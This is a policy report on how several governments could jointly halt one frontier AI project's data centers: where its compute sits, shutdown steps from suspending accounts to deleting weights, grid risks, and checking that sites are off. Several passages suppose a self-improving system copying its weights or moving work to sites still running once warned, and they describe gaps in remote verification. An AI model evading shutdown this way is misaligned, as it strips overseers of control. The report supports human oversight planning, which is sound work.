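# Shutting down one AI project whose data centers lie in several countries

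## One AI project, several host governments

A coordinated shutdown halts one AI project's data centers in several countries, under a common plan and at an agreed time. The idea comes from emergency planning for advanced AI. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models, and some of their machines are outside the company's home country. A government that judged one such project an immediate danger could send police to the data centers on its own soil. For data centers elsewhere, it would need help from the governments there or some way to compel the company from a distance.

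Most proposals for stopping AI cover more than one project. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the tools governments would need to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to stop developers from building AI that could permanently disempower humanity until they can build it safely. Shutting down one project is a smaller job because it involves one company's staff and a limited number of sites. It may also be more urgent, since treaties can take years to negotiate and an emergency may not allow that much time.

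### The parts of a frontier project

A frontier project is one developer's effort to train and run the most capable AI models. It includes the staff, chips and models. Compute is the chips' processing capacity, which analysts often measure in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 chip from the US company Nvidia.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI data centers through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as a group of neighboring buildings, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, that share an owner or operator and house hardware specialized for AI. The largest on its list, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, draws 1,246 megawatts, enough for a city the size of San Diego, and has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Satellites can detect large data centers and their power supply at home or abroad, according to If Anyone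 Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* But satellite images can leave it unclear who owns a site's chips and who uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

The owner and user of a data center are often different companies. Oracle owns the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, and Amazon owns the New Carlisle site that serves Anthropic. The two companies can also be from different countries. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* that Anthropic, an American developer, has agreed to pay $45 billion over six years for capacity on a West Virginia campus owned by Nscale, a London firm. Someone who wants to halt a site has to know which of these parties can switch it off.

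The model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models (which developers publish for anyone to download) at about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive.

In an emergency, it matters whether a developer is using compute for training or inference. Training makes a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights on large amounts of data, while inference runs a model that already exists. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Training also produces many copies of the weights, because many chips hold them at once and engineers save checkpoints along the way. No one has a method for proving to another government that a developer has deleted every copy. Powering down the chips stops a model from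 running on them but doesn't delete its copies.

### Home states and host states

Some reasons for spreading a project across borders are commercial. Services that answer people in real time benefit from being near them, because distance adds delay, while training involves no such back-and-forth and can happen far away. Fortune (2025) gives this as one reason for the data center boom in Johor, Malaysia. Customers may also have to keep their data within a region. AWS's *Regional availability by models* describes how Amazon's cloud can confine requests to a chosen geography, such as the European Union, Japan or India. Confining the work to one country can also cost more. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers who require US-only inference with recent models pay 1.1 times the standard rate.

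Governments also try to attract these projects. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a planned site in Abu Dhabi as the first partnership in a program to help interested countries build AI capacity, and pairs it with Emirati investment in data centers in the United States.

The home state is the country whose law governs the developer as a company. A host state is a country where some of the project's data centers stand. Anthropic is an American company, so its home state is the United States. Anthropic says in *Where are your servers located?* that it may by default route commercial customers' requests to the United States, Australia and selected countries in Europe and Asia. When a request runs on chips in Australia, Australia is a host state. The home state is usually also a host, and for the largest American developers it is the main one.

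Countries where sites have only been announced should not count as hosts yet, and a shutdown plan that names particular host states will need frequent revision. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects about two million H100-equivalents for Abu Dhabi in early 2028 but lists none running in November 2026. In September, after Iranian attacks, the UAE was redesigning the single campus as a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026). OpenAI paused its plans to lease there the same month, according to the Russian business wire ПРАЙМ in *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026). It had already paused a British project in April, citing regulation and energy costs, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

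### The assumption of rapid self-improvement

When governments close a dangerous business that operates across borders, they don't take every step within the same hour. The case for moving faster against an AI project rests on the assumption that one project might someday run a system that speeds up its own improvement until nobody can stop it, and that governments would have only hours or days to act. The discussion below treats this as an assumption to be tested.

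The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and quickly surpass human intelligence, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. It says that AI had not reached this point and that the outcome was not inevitable. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, nonetheless put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

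Anthropic's evidence for acceleration is substantial. Its staff gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could reach. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. But people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

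Favaro and Clark write that the rare misbehavior in today's models might compound as models build their successors, growing more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. They also allow that well-behaved models might find new safety methods or wisely halt development. They do not claim that people would lose control within days.

How much a few days matter depends on the work that AI cannot speed up. Favaro and Clark invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI does a fraction p of the work k times as fast, and the rest goes at the old pace, the whole process speeds up by

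S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

If AI does 90% of the research a hundred times as fast as people did, research as a whole moves about nine times as fast, and during a three-day delay by governments the project makes roughly four weeks of progress at the old pace. If AI does 99%, research moves about 50 times as fast, and the same three days bring five months of progress. These figures are only illustrative, but four weeks of progress would seldom separate a system that people can control from one that they cannot, while five months might. The claim that "hours or days" matter therefore depends on AI taking over the last few percent of human work in the laboratory, or on the system already being very close to escaping human control.

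Some observers discount the whole picture. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick found "some marketing" in Anthropic's account, along with a lot of sincere belief. But the concern extends beyond one company. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed a July 2026 call for a global effort to manage the risks of advanced AI, and OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, as The Standard reported in *Tech employees call for US backed global effort*. This shows support for preparing, but falls well short of agreement that an emergency would unfold in days.

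### The argument and its critics

Granted the assumption, the case for a coordinated shutdown has four premises, each with its natural opponents.

1. The project's compute lies in several jurisdictions. Anyone who counts chips may object that most of them stand in US data centers.
2. The residual compute, which is what still runs after one state has acted, is enough to continue the dangerous activity. People who locate the danger in training would object, since a new frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips.
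3. No single state can reach all of the compute. Those who trust the home state's hold over the company would object that one order to headquarters can stop machines abroad.
4. Governments that act one after another give the project useful warning. Developers who intend to comply would object that they have no use for a warning.

Therefore several states must act at nearly the same time.

The first three premises establish only that several states must act, which they could do over a month. Premise 4 gives a reason to act at nearly the same time. The first closure would serve as a warning, and people at the project, or the system itself, might then copy the weights or move work to sites that are still running. Rapid self-improvement is a separate reason for haste, because the system goes on improving wherever it still has chips, even if nobody at the project learns of the first closure. Someone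 who rejects one of these reasons may still accept the conclusion because of the other.

The word "enough" in Premise 2 is ambiguous. Running one copy of a model takes very little computing power, which is why Barnett thinks inference is so much harder to restrain than training. A research effort to improve the model takes far more, because thousands of copies must work and test their ideas at once. A large foreign site could support that effort, but a few racks in a rented hall could not. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that one operating data center in Johor has the capacity of 584,000 H100s, though the owner of its chips is unknown. If each copy of a model occupied 16 H100s, a site of that size could run about 36,000 copies at once.

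The size of the first halt therefore matters. If progress were proportional to compute, and the first government stopped nine tenths of it, the remaining tenth would need ten days to do what the whole project had done in one. A big enough halt gives the other governments more time to act, so long as the project cannot replace the lost chips. This weakens the case for all of them acting in the same hour, at least where one state holds most of the compute. Slowing the project does not help if even a single running copy of the AI could do the harm.

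Even a perfectly timed shutdown reaches only the project's own sites. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), switching a system off works where people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to machines they can reach and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Once other people or systems have acted on its output, stopping the original may help but won't undo the damage. If someone has already copied the weights elsewhere, closing the project's sites won't stop that copy from running. A coordinated shutdown is therefore useful for a limited time, after someone has recognized the danger and before a working copy exists elsewhere.

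### Three conditions for acting together

To carry out the conclusion, governments that accept it must first agree on the trigger, the finding or event that warrants a shutdown. Favaro and Clark similarly argue that any credible pause in AI development must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They are discussing a pause by several developers in several countries, but governments hosting a single project would have the same disputes about evidence. Preparation also has some reluctant supporters. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed the July statement because a planned approach is better than panic, The Decoder reported.

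The necessary states must also join. A host state with too few chips to sustain the dangerous activity can stay out without undermining the plan. A necessary host state that refuses to join, or delays until joining is pointless, is a holdout. It may also be a safe haven, a jurisdiction to which the project can move because enforcement there is weak or refused. A country with no part in the project today could also become a safe haven if it has spare chips to offer.

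Finally, the governments must act fast enough. The coordination delay runs from the first government's decision to act until the last necessary government has acted. States could shorten it through standing consent, which is permission given in advance that takes effect when stated conditions are met. The delay has to be shorter than the time left before the system is beyond control, but nobody can measure that time, so governments could know how long their delay is without knowing whether it is short enough. Barnett finds no clear points of no return in AI development and warns that people may recognize one only after passing it.

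## Where frontier AI compute is located

The argument for a coordinated shutdown assumes that a project's compute lies in several jurisdictions. Testing that assumption requires distinguishing between the country where an AI chip is located, the company that owns it, the developer that uses it and the developer's home country, because these can differ widely. At the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, for example, the Emirati company G42 will probably own the chips, according to Epoch AI, but the intended user is OpenAI, a US company.

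In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) similarly distinguish between the country where a firm has its headquarters and the country where the work takes place. In their map of the AI supply chain, companies headquartered in Switzerland appear at nine points, but work at only one point takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies appear at one point, while work at four takes place in Vietnam. They warn that neither connection alone establishes government control.

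### National shares

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the United States' share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined.

The estimate relies on customs records from importing countries, since most AI chips cross a border between the factory and the data center. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database that combines these records with domestic production figures, which cover the chips China makes for itself. Customs forms list goods and their value, so anyone using them has to convert shipments into computing capacity and allow for re-exports.

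Those onward shipments are a weak point in the estimate. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The estimate also counts delivered chips that are still waiting for a building or for power. Most importantly for a shutdown, customs records don't show who uses the servers. A server that enters Malaysia may be used by a company in California or in Shanghai.

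Estimates from 2025, based on lists of known clusters, gave a similar picture. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimated that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, and less than 5% of high-performance AI compute was in the European Union. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also found an American majority, with China second. The Federal Reserve (2026), using the same kind of data, cautioned that the Chinese numbers cover only verified systems and are therefore lower bounds. The 75% figure for 2025 and the 72% figure for 2026 measure different things, so the difference between them is not evidence that compute is leaving the United States.

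Even a small percentage of the world's AI compute is a lot. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If 18% of that compute was outside the United States and China, it was equivalent to 3.6 million H100s, about twice what OpenAI was using at the time.

### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the American companies known as hyperscalers for their large data center fleets, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share is close to the 72% located in the United States only by coincidence. A chip that Microsoft keeps in Europe counts only toward the 71%, while one that xAI (now part of SpaceX) owns in Memphis counts only toward the 72%.

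Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The world total is less certain because it depends on how long new chips take to install. If they take three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running and OpenAI had 11% of them. If they take six months, the total was about 12 million and OpenAI's share was 14%. Anthropic probably had over one million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's compute, but they also use it for cloud customers, advertising and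 recommendations, and their frontier laboratories may have had about half of it.

These estimates leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including them would add roughly a quarter to each developer's total. OpenAI receives some of the revenue from this compute but does not control its operation, so a government that wanted to halt it would have to deal with Microsoft or Amazon. This compute is also likely to be abroad, because cloud companies sell access to the models region by region.

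Developers also rent computing capacity from their rivals. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, and part of Colossus 2. An order to close xAI's data centers would therefore also interrupt Anthropic's work.

### Known sites of the main developers

The table below covers six American developers. The power figures give capacity for computing equipment alone; cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%. Most entries come from Epoch AI. Those for Norway, San Antonio and xAI's Atlanta site come from Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's site data. The planned capacities in Michigan and New Mexico come from Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker*. The Columbus figure is a SemiAnalysis estimate reported in Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

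| Developer | Site | Country | Chip owner | Power (MW) | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilene, Texas | United States | Oracle | 824 | Operating |
| OpenAI | Saline Township, Michigan | United States | Unclear | Over 1,000 planned | Under construction |
| OpenAI | Doña Ana County, New Mexico | United States | Unclear | Up to 1,500 planned | Under construction |
| OpenAI (unconfirmed) | Øvrebø | Norway | CoreWeave | 42 | Operating |
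| OpenAI | Abu Dhabi | United Arab Emirates | G42 (likely) | 1,000 planned | Under construction; OpenAI's leasing plans paused |
| OpenAI | Stargate UK | United Kingdom | Unclear | Unclear | Announced, then paused |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | United States | Amazon | 1,037 | Operating |
| Anthropic | Colossus 1, Memphis | United States | SpaceX/xAI | Unclear | Operating |
| Anthropic | Cloud capacity in Australia, Europe and Asia | Several | Cloud companies | Undisclosed | Operating |
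| Google | Columbus area, Ohio | United States | Google | About 500 for AI | Operating |
| Google | Pryor, Oklahoma | United States | Google | Unclear (637,000 H100-equivalents) | Operating |
| Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | United States | Microsoft | 636 | Operating |
| Microsoft | San Antonio, Texas | United States | Microsoft | 47 | Operating |
| Meta | Prometheus, Ohio | United States | Meta | 676 | Operating |
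| SpaceX/xAI | Colossus 2, Memphis | United States | SpaceX/xAI | 1,246 | Operating, partly for Anthropic |
| SpaceX/xAI | Atlanta, Georgia | United States | SpaceX/xAI | 17 | Operating |

Such a list is bound to miss foreign sites. Epoch AI estimates that its data cover 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%, and most of its sites are American even though it accepts smaller ones abroad. Many data centers under 100 megawatts go unnoticed. Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside, the main thing analysts look for in satellite images. Google, Microsoft and Meta all have data centers abroad, so the lack of foreign entries for them in the table is weak evidence of where their models run.

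Megawatts are also only a rough guide to compute. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in northern China, has less than two thirds of the Norwegian building's compute despite having four times its power, because it runs on Nvidia's weaker H20 chips. China's own chips do not yet close this gap at the largest scale. Huawei's data center at Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

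DayOne Nusajaya, the large site in Johor, Malaysia, is missing from the table because nobody has publicly tied it to a developer. It has 473 megawatts, and an earlier edition of Epoch AI's list ranked it fifth in the world by power. If one of the six developers were its main user, Malaysia would matter more to a shutdown than any European country does today.

### The Gulf

ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push* reported that the first phase of Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, was to bring 200 megawatts in 2026, followed by a gigawatt, on a 5-gigawatt campus. SiliconANGLE (2025) gave the site's area as 10 square miles. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

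Data Center Map lists the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026, but in late November, after that quarter had ended, Epoch AI still classed the site as under construction. OpenAI's pause on leasing and the redesign after the Iranian attacks make the opening date and the eventual user uncertain.

Chip supply is another constraint. Reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Two years of deliveries at that rate would total 200,000 chips, and each would have to match ten H100s to supply the two million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects for early 2028. A B300, one of Nvidia's recent chips, matches about two and a half. The projection therefore depends on much more powerful chips, more generous export terms, or both.

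Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, has large plans too, but so far they make the country only a possible future host.

### Europe and Australia

Norway has the clearest European candidate for a site that already serves a frontier project. The American cloud company CoreWeave has about 20,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to roughly 51,000 H100s, in a building at Øvrebø owned by the data center company Bulk Infrastructure. The site data that Globaia republishes list the site as operating since July 2025 but OpenAI's presence there as only "speculative", so a government planning a shutdown would first have to find out whether OpenAI uses the building.

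The rest of Europe has little at this scale. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that, as of June 2026, all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe combined appeared to have less compute than New Carlisle alone. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for "AI gigafactories", its name for very large computing clusters, but a year later nobody had begun to build one. Demand may be a bigger problem than paperwork, since clusters of this kind usually need a frontier developer as their anchor customer and, according to the think tank interface, Europe has too few. France has gigawatt-scale plans, which at best would match what the leading companies built years earlier.

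Even a change of policy would take years to affect where compute is located. In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a fictional scenario, Europe decides in 2026 to raise its share of world compute from 5% to 15%, and most of the new capacity comes online in 2030 or 2031.

Smaller sites can appear faster. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues listed Australia among countries with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Epoch AI estimates that by August, the Australian company Firmus was running 18,400 Nvidia chips in Melbourne, equivalent to about 46,000 H100s. The chips' user is unknown.

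### Training across several sites

A project can also have foreign sites that take part in training, and these would matter more to a shutdown than sites that only answer customers. The usual method for training across several sites gives each one a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data. After working through a batch of data, a site computes a gradient, which is a list containing one suggested adjustment for every weight. The sites exchange their gradients, average them and all make the same update:

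w_new = w_old − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here w stands for the weights, g₁ to gₙ for the gradients from n sites, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. The copies stay identical because every site applies the same average. The sites repeat the cycle many thousands of times.

Distance itself is a small obstacle, since a signal crosses 6,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about 30 milliseconds. The volume of data is a larger one. A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so at two bytes per entry, the gradient of a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes. A connection carrying 10 terabits per second moves that in 1.6 seconds, but one carrying 100 gigabits per second needs 160 seconds, during which expensive chips may sit idle. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer campuses close enough to link with a lot of fiber.

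Sites can also train a model together with less data traffic between them. For example, if each site makes a hundred updates on its own before the sites compare results, traffic falls a hundredfold, but the copies of the model drift apart between comparisons, which can make training less effective. In reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, distant sites can run the model on the tasks and send back only the attempts. They need updated weights from time to time, but don't have to exchange gradients constantly. A foreign site built for inference could contribute to training in this way.

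Training across campuses is a growing focus of the industry, according to Data Center Richness, which gives Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus as examples. The Omaha cluster crosses the state line into Iowa, but neither cluster crosses a national border. Public evidence doesn't show whether any frontier training run has used chips in two countries. Developers seldom disclose where a run took place, and their data center rental terms are often secret.

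If a training run does span countries, a foreign country's share of the chips will understate its government's importance to a shutdown. When sites train by averaging gradients, even a site with a tenth of the chips needs a complete copy of the weights. If the other sites were shut down, it could continue the run more slowly.

### How much of the spread is real

So far, the five most powerful AI data centers known to Epoch AI are all in the United States, and together they have about a hundred times the power of the Norwegian building. Inference is more spread out, as Anthropic's use of cloud capacity abroad shows. The critics who count chips are therefore right that most of the compute is in the United States, but the premise only requires some of it to be elsewhere, which is true today for at least Anthropic. It is not known how much compute any developer in the table has outside the United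 States.

Even the Norwegian building could be useful to a project, because it could run about 3,200 copies of a model at 16 H100s per copy. If OpenAI uses the building, it would have provided about 3% of the company's compute at the end of 2025.

The planned sites would increase the amount of compute abroad more than its share of the total. OpenAI expects its data center capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 gigawatts, a finished one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi would equal about a twelfth of that. But the site is projected to have two million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. Even a small foreign share could therefore be enough to run what was recently an entire frontier project.

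Governments get some notice of such changes when a data center has to be built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that going from approval to first operation takes about 22 months in the UAE, before any delay from the war, 24 months in the United States, and two to three years in most other countries. Some plans also fall through. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene and that Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI had planned another site, banned future data centers. Governments get much less notice when a project leases a finished data center, as Anthropic did when it took over Colossus 1 from another frontier project. A site in Johor or Melbourne could change hands the same way.

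## How a government could halt a data center

A government that orders a "shutdown" could mean anything from suspending customers' accounts to removing the chips. The mildest steps take minutes but leave most of a project's work running. The table below lists six grades of shutdown. The times are rough and assume that people at the site cooperate. The legal authority for each step varies by country.

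| Step | Who must act | Time needed | Can it be reversed? | What keeps running | How another government could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend customer access | Developer, or the cloud company selling access | Minutes to hours | Yes, almost at once | Training and the developer's own use of the model | Try to use the model as a customer |
| Stop the workload | Developer, or the company running the chips | Minutes | Yes, from the last saved checkpoint | The chips, and other customers' work | Operator's logs; a fall in power use |
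| Cut outside networks | Site operator, or the companies that own the cables | Minutes to hours | Yes | All work that needs no outside connection | Remote tests of public connections; inspectors for private cables |
| Remove power | Site operator, utility and whoever controls the generators | Minutes to hours | Yes, though some hardware may fail on restarting | Nothing on site, but stored weights survive | Power readings, heat images, inspectors |
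| Seize hardware | Police or court officers, with technicians | Hours to seal a building; days or weeks to empty it | Yes, if the chips come back in working order | The project's other sites | Inspectors count chips against an inventory |
| Delete weights | Everyone who holds a copy | Minutes per copy, once found | No, if the last copy goes | The chips, which can run other models | No known method |

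### From suspended accounts to deleted weights

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Cloud companies also routinely cut off customers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists this among the controls that governments could use today. But the emergency assumed here involves a system working to improve itself inside the company, which it can do without customers.

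Stopping that work means ending the jobs running on the chips, which the developer's engineers can do with a few commands. The chips stay on, and a training run can later resume from its last checkpoint. A foreign government would see at most a fall in power use. Software can also distinguish training from other computing by its pattern of power, memory and network use, and Ansari cites an accuracy of 95% across ten types of model. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who want to disguise their computing.

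The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A company that ignored a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) reported that the bill had not passed by late November and that Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress convened.

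Cutting a site's outside connections stops people elsewhere from using or directing its machines, and the machines from acting on anything outside. It also disrupts training that spans several sites. A large campus could keep training or doing research by itself, because its chips would still be connected to each other.

A milder option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text answers are small enough to pass through a slow link, but the gradients of a large training run are not, so customers would keep their service while large training runs would become impractical. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough, though inspectors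 would need access to the site. The limit may be too weak for the emergency considered here, since a dangerous model that already exists could keep running inside each group.

Once the power is cut, seizing the hardware does little more to stop the computing. But it keeps the operator from switching the machines back on if the government later changes its mind, loses a court case or stops monitoring the site. Sealing the building provides most of this benefit without moving hundreds of thousands of chips.

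Deletion is the only step aimed at the model itself, and it may conflict with the later investigation. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says companies would have to preserve model weights and telemetry (automatic records of what a system did) as evidence. Investigators could hardly establish what went wrong without them. A government that wants both safety and evidence would probably keep a copy of the model under guard on disconnected storage and decide later whether to erase it.

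### Removing the power

Operators design data centers to survive power cuts, so cutting the grid supply may not stop the chips. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes how the backup systems work. A government would have to cut off each source of power in turn.

1. **Grid supply.** The utility or the site's operator opens the circuit breakers that connect the site to the grid. This can take minutes.
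2. **Batteries.** Backup batteries take over instantly. Some sites have central units of 2 to 5 megawatts, and others put a small unit of 3 or 4 kilowatts in each rack of computers. The batteries last only long enough to bridge a short disturbance or start a generator. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts.
3. **Backup generators.** These can run for as long as they have fuel. Someone has to stop them and make sure that they don't start again.
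4. **On-site power plants.** Some campuses have their own, and may never have connected them to the grid. The utility has no breaker to open there, so a government would need the plant's operator or its gas supplier.

If the utility cuts the grid supply first, the generators may start and keep the site running. In a planned shutdown, the operator would end the computing jobs, then disable the generators and any on-site power plant, open the grid breakers, and finally disconnect the batteries or let them run down.

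Local officials can halt a data center by cutting its power, as a fire department in the United Arab Emirates did on March 1, 2026, after objects struck an Amazon data center and started a fire. The fire department shut off power to both the building and its generators, Amazon said in a notice reproduced in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. More than five hours after the strike, the company was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on. The incident occurred during Iranian strikes on the country, although Amazon did not confirm the connection, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The case shows that a host state can keep a foreign company's data center shut down by withholding permission to restart, but it is weak evidence of how a company would respond to an order it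 opposed, because nobody at the site had a reason to resist firefighters.

Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires large electricity users such as data centers, except critical ones, to accept curtailment (a compulsory cut in the power they draw) when the grid operator has to disconnect customers to prevent a wider failure. The requirement applies to users served at transmission voltage and connected after December 31, 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation*.

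The state's utility commission applied the law in July 2026 to a planned 260-megawatt AI data center that Crusoe was developing with Google beside a wind farm. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* reports that the site must fully disconnect from the grid within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, with an hour's notice "when practicable". Crusoe objected that such fast shutdowns would damage servers and lose data. The commission replied, in effect, that Crusoe had accepted this risk in return for a faster connection.

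The Texas law is meant to protect the grid, not to stop computation. Utility Dive reported that a separate voluntary program under the law lets users of 75 megawatts or more either reduce demand or switch to backup generation when a utility asks. The wider site in the Crusoe case also has 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines under construction, more than three times what the data center will need. A government that wanted to halt an AI project could copy the half-hour deadline and the chain of command from the grid operator to the site, but it would need a separate order covering the generators and turbines.

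### The risk to the grid

Sudden disconnection can also harm everyone else on the grid. On the evening of July 10, 2024, protective equipment failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the territory of Dominion, Virginia's main utility. Automatic switches repeatedly tried to restore the line, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, but many data centers switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip, and the total reached about 1,500 megawatts, more than Colossus 2 draws. Much of it did not return for hours.

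NERC found that the data centers' own controls had disconnected all of this load. The computers had switched to backup power. The event shows that abrupt disconnection is dangerous, and also that losing grid power does not necessarily stop a data center.

A grid has to match generation to demand at every moment. When a large load disappears, generators speed up, which raises the frequency. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. Generators already at their minimum output can't cut back any further, according to Power Magazine. After one such loss in 2024, the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above its nominal level, and operators switched off equipment that normally supports it, but nothing failed.

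The same thing happened on a larger scale on July 22, 2026. Data centers using about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power, the most that the regional grid operator, PJM, had ever seen, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). The first data centers to disconnect raised the voltage, which caused more to disconnect. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the standard allows 30. According to PJM, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, complained that data centers were "disconnecting too early".

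These two events suggest that a large American grid could survive the abrupt loss of any one AI site now operating. PJM lost 3.8% of its load in 2026 and had neighboring grids to absorb some of the surplus. Smaller grids have less capacity to absorb such a loss. A 1-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi would account for about 5% of current Emirati demand, a larger share than PJM lost.

Most of this risk disappears if the operator ends the computing jobs in stages and the grid operator reduces generation to match. But more people must then know about the shutdown beforehand, including grid operators in every country with a large site. NERC also warns that reconnecting too much load at once can cause problems, so a plan should also cover the restart.

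Grid rules may also help governments find out whom to call. Wharton describes draft NERC rules that would register the owner and the operator of each computing site of 50 megawatts or more that connects to the high-voltage grid. The rules cover only North America, but with a comparable register in each host state, governments would know in advance which company can cut a site's electricity.

### Checking that a site is off

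A government that halts its own site will want to know that the others have done the same. It can start with electricity readings, but a grid meter can read zero while a site runs on its own generators, as could have happened in Virginia. The government would therefore also need readings from the generators or some independent sign, such as heat. Infrared images can reveal a working data center from a distance, according to Ansari.

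Remote methods can show that most of a large site has stopped, but they can't rule out that a small part is still running. The Colossus 2 data center draws about 830 watts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, a copy of a model that needs 16 H100s would use about 13 kilowatts, around a hundred-thousandth of what the whole site draws. Lighting and pumps in an otherwise idle building could use more than that. Remote checks may therefore be good enough if the danger lies in research on a huge scale, but someone has to go inside if even a single running copy is dangerous.

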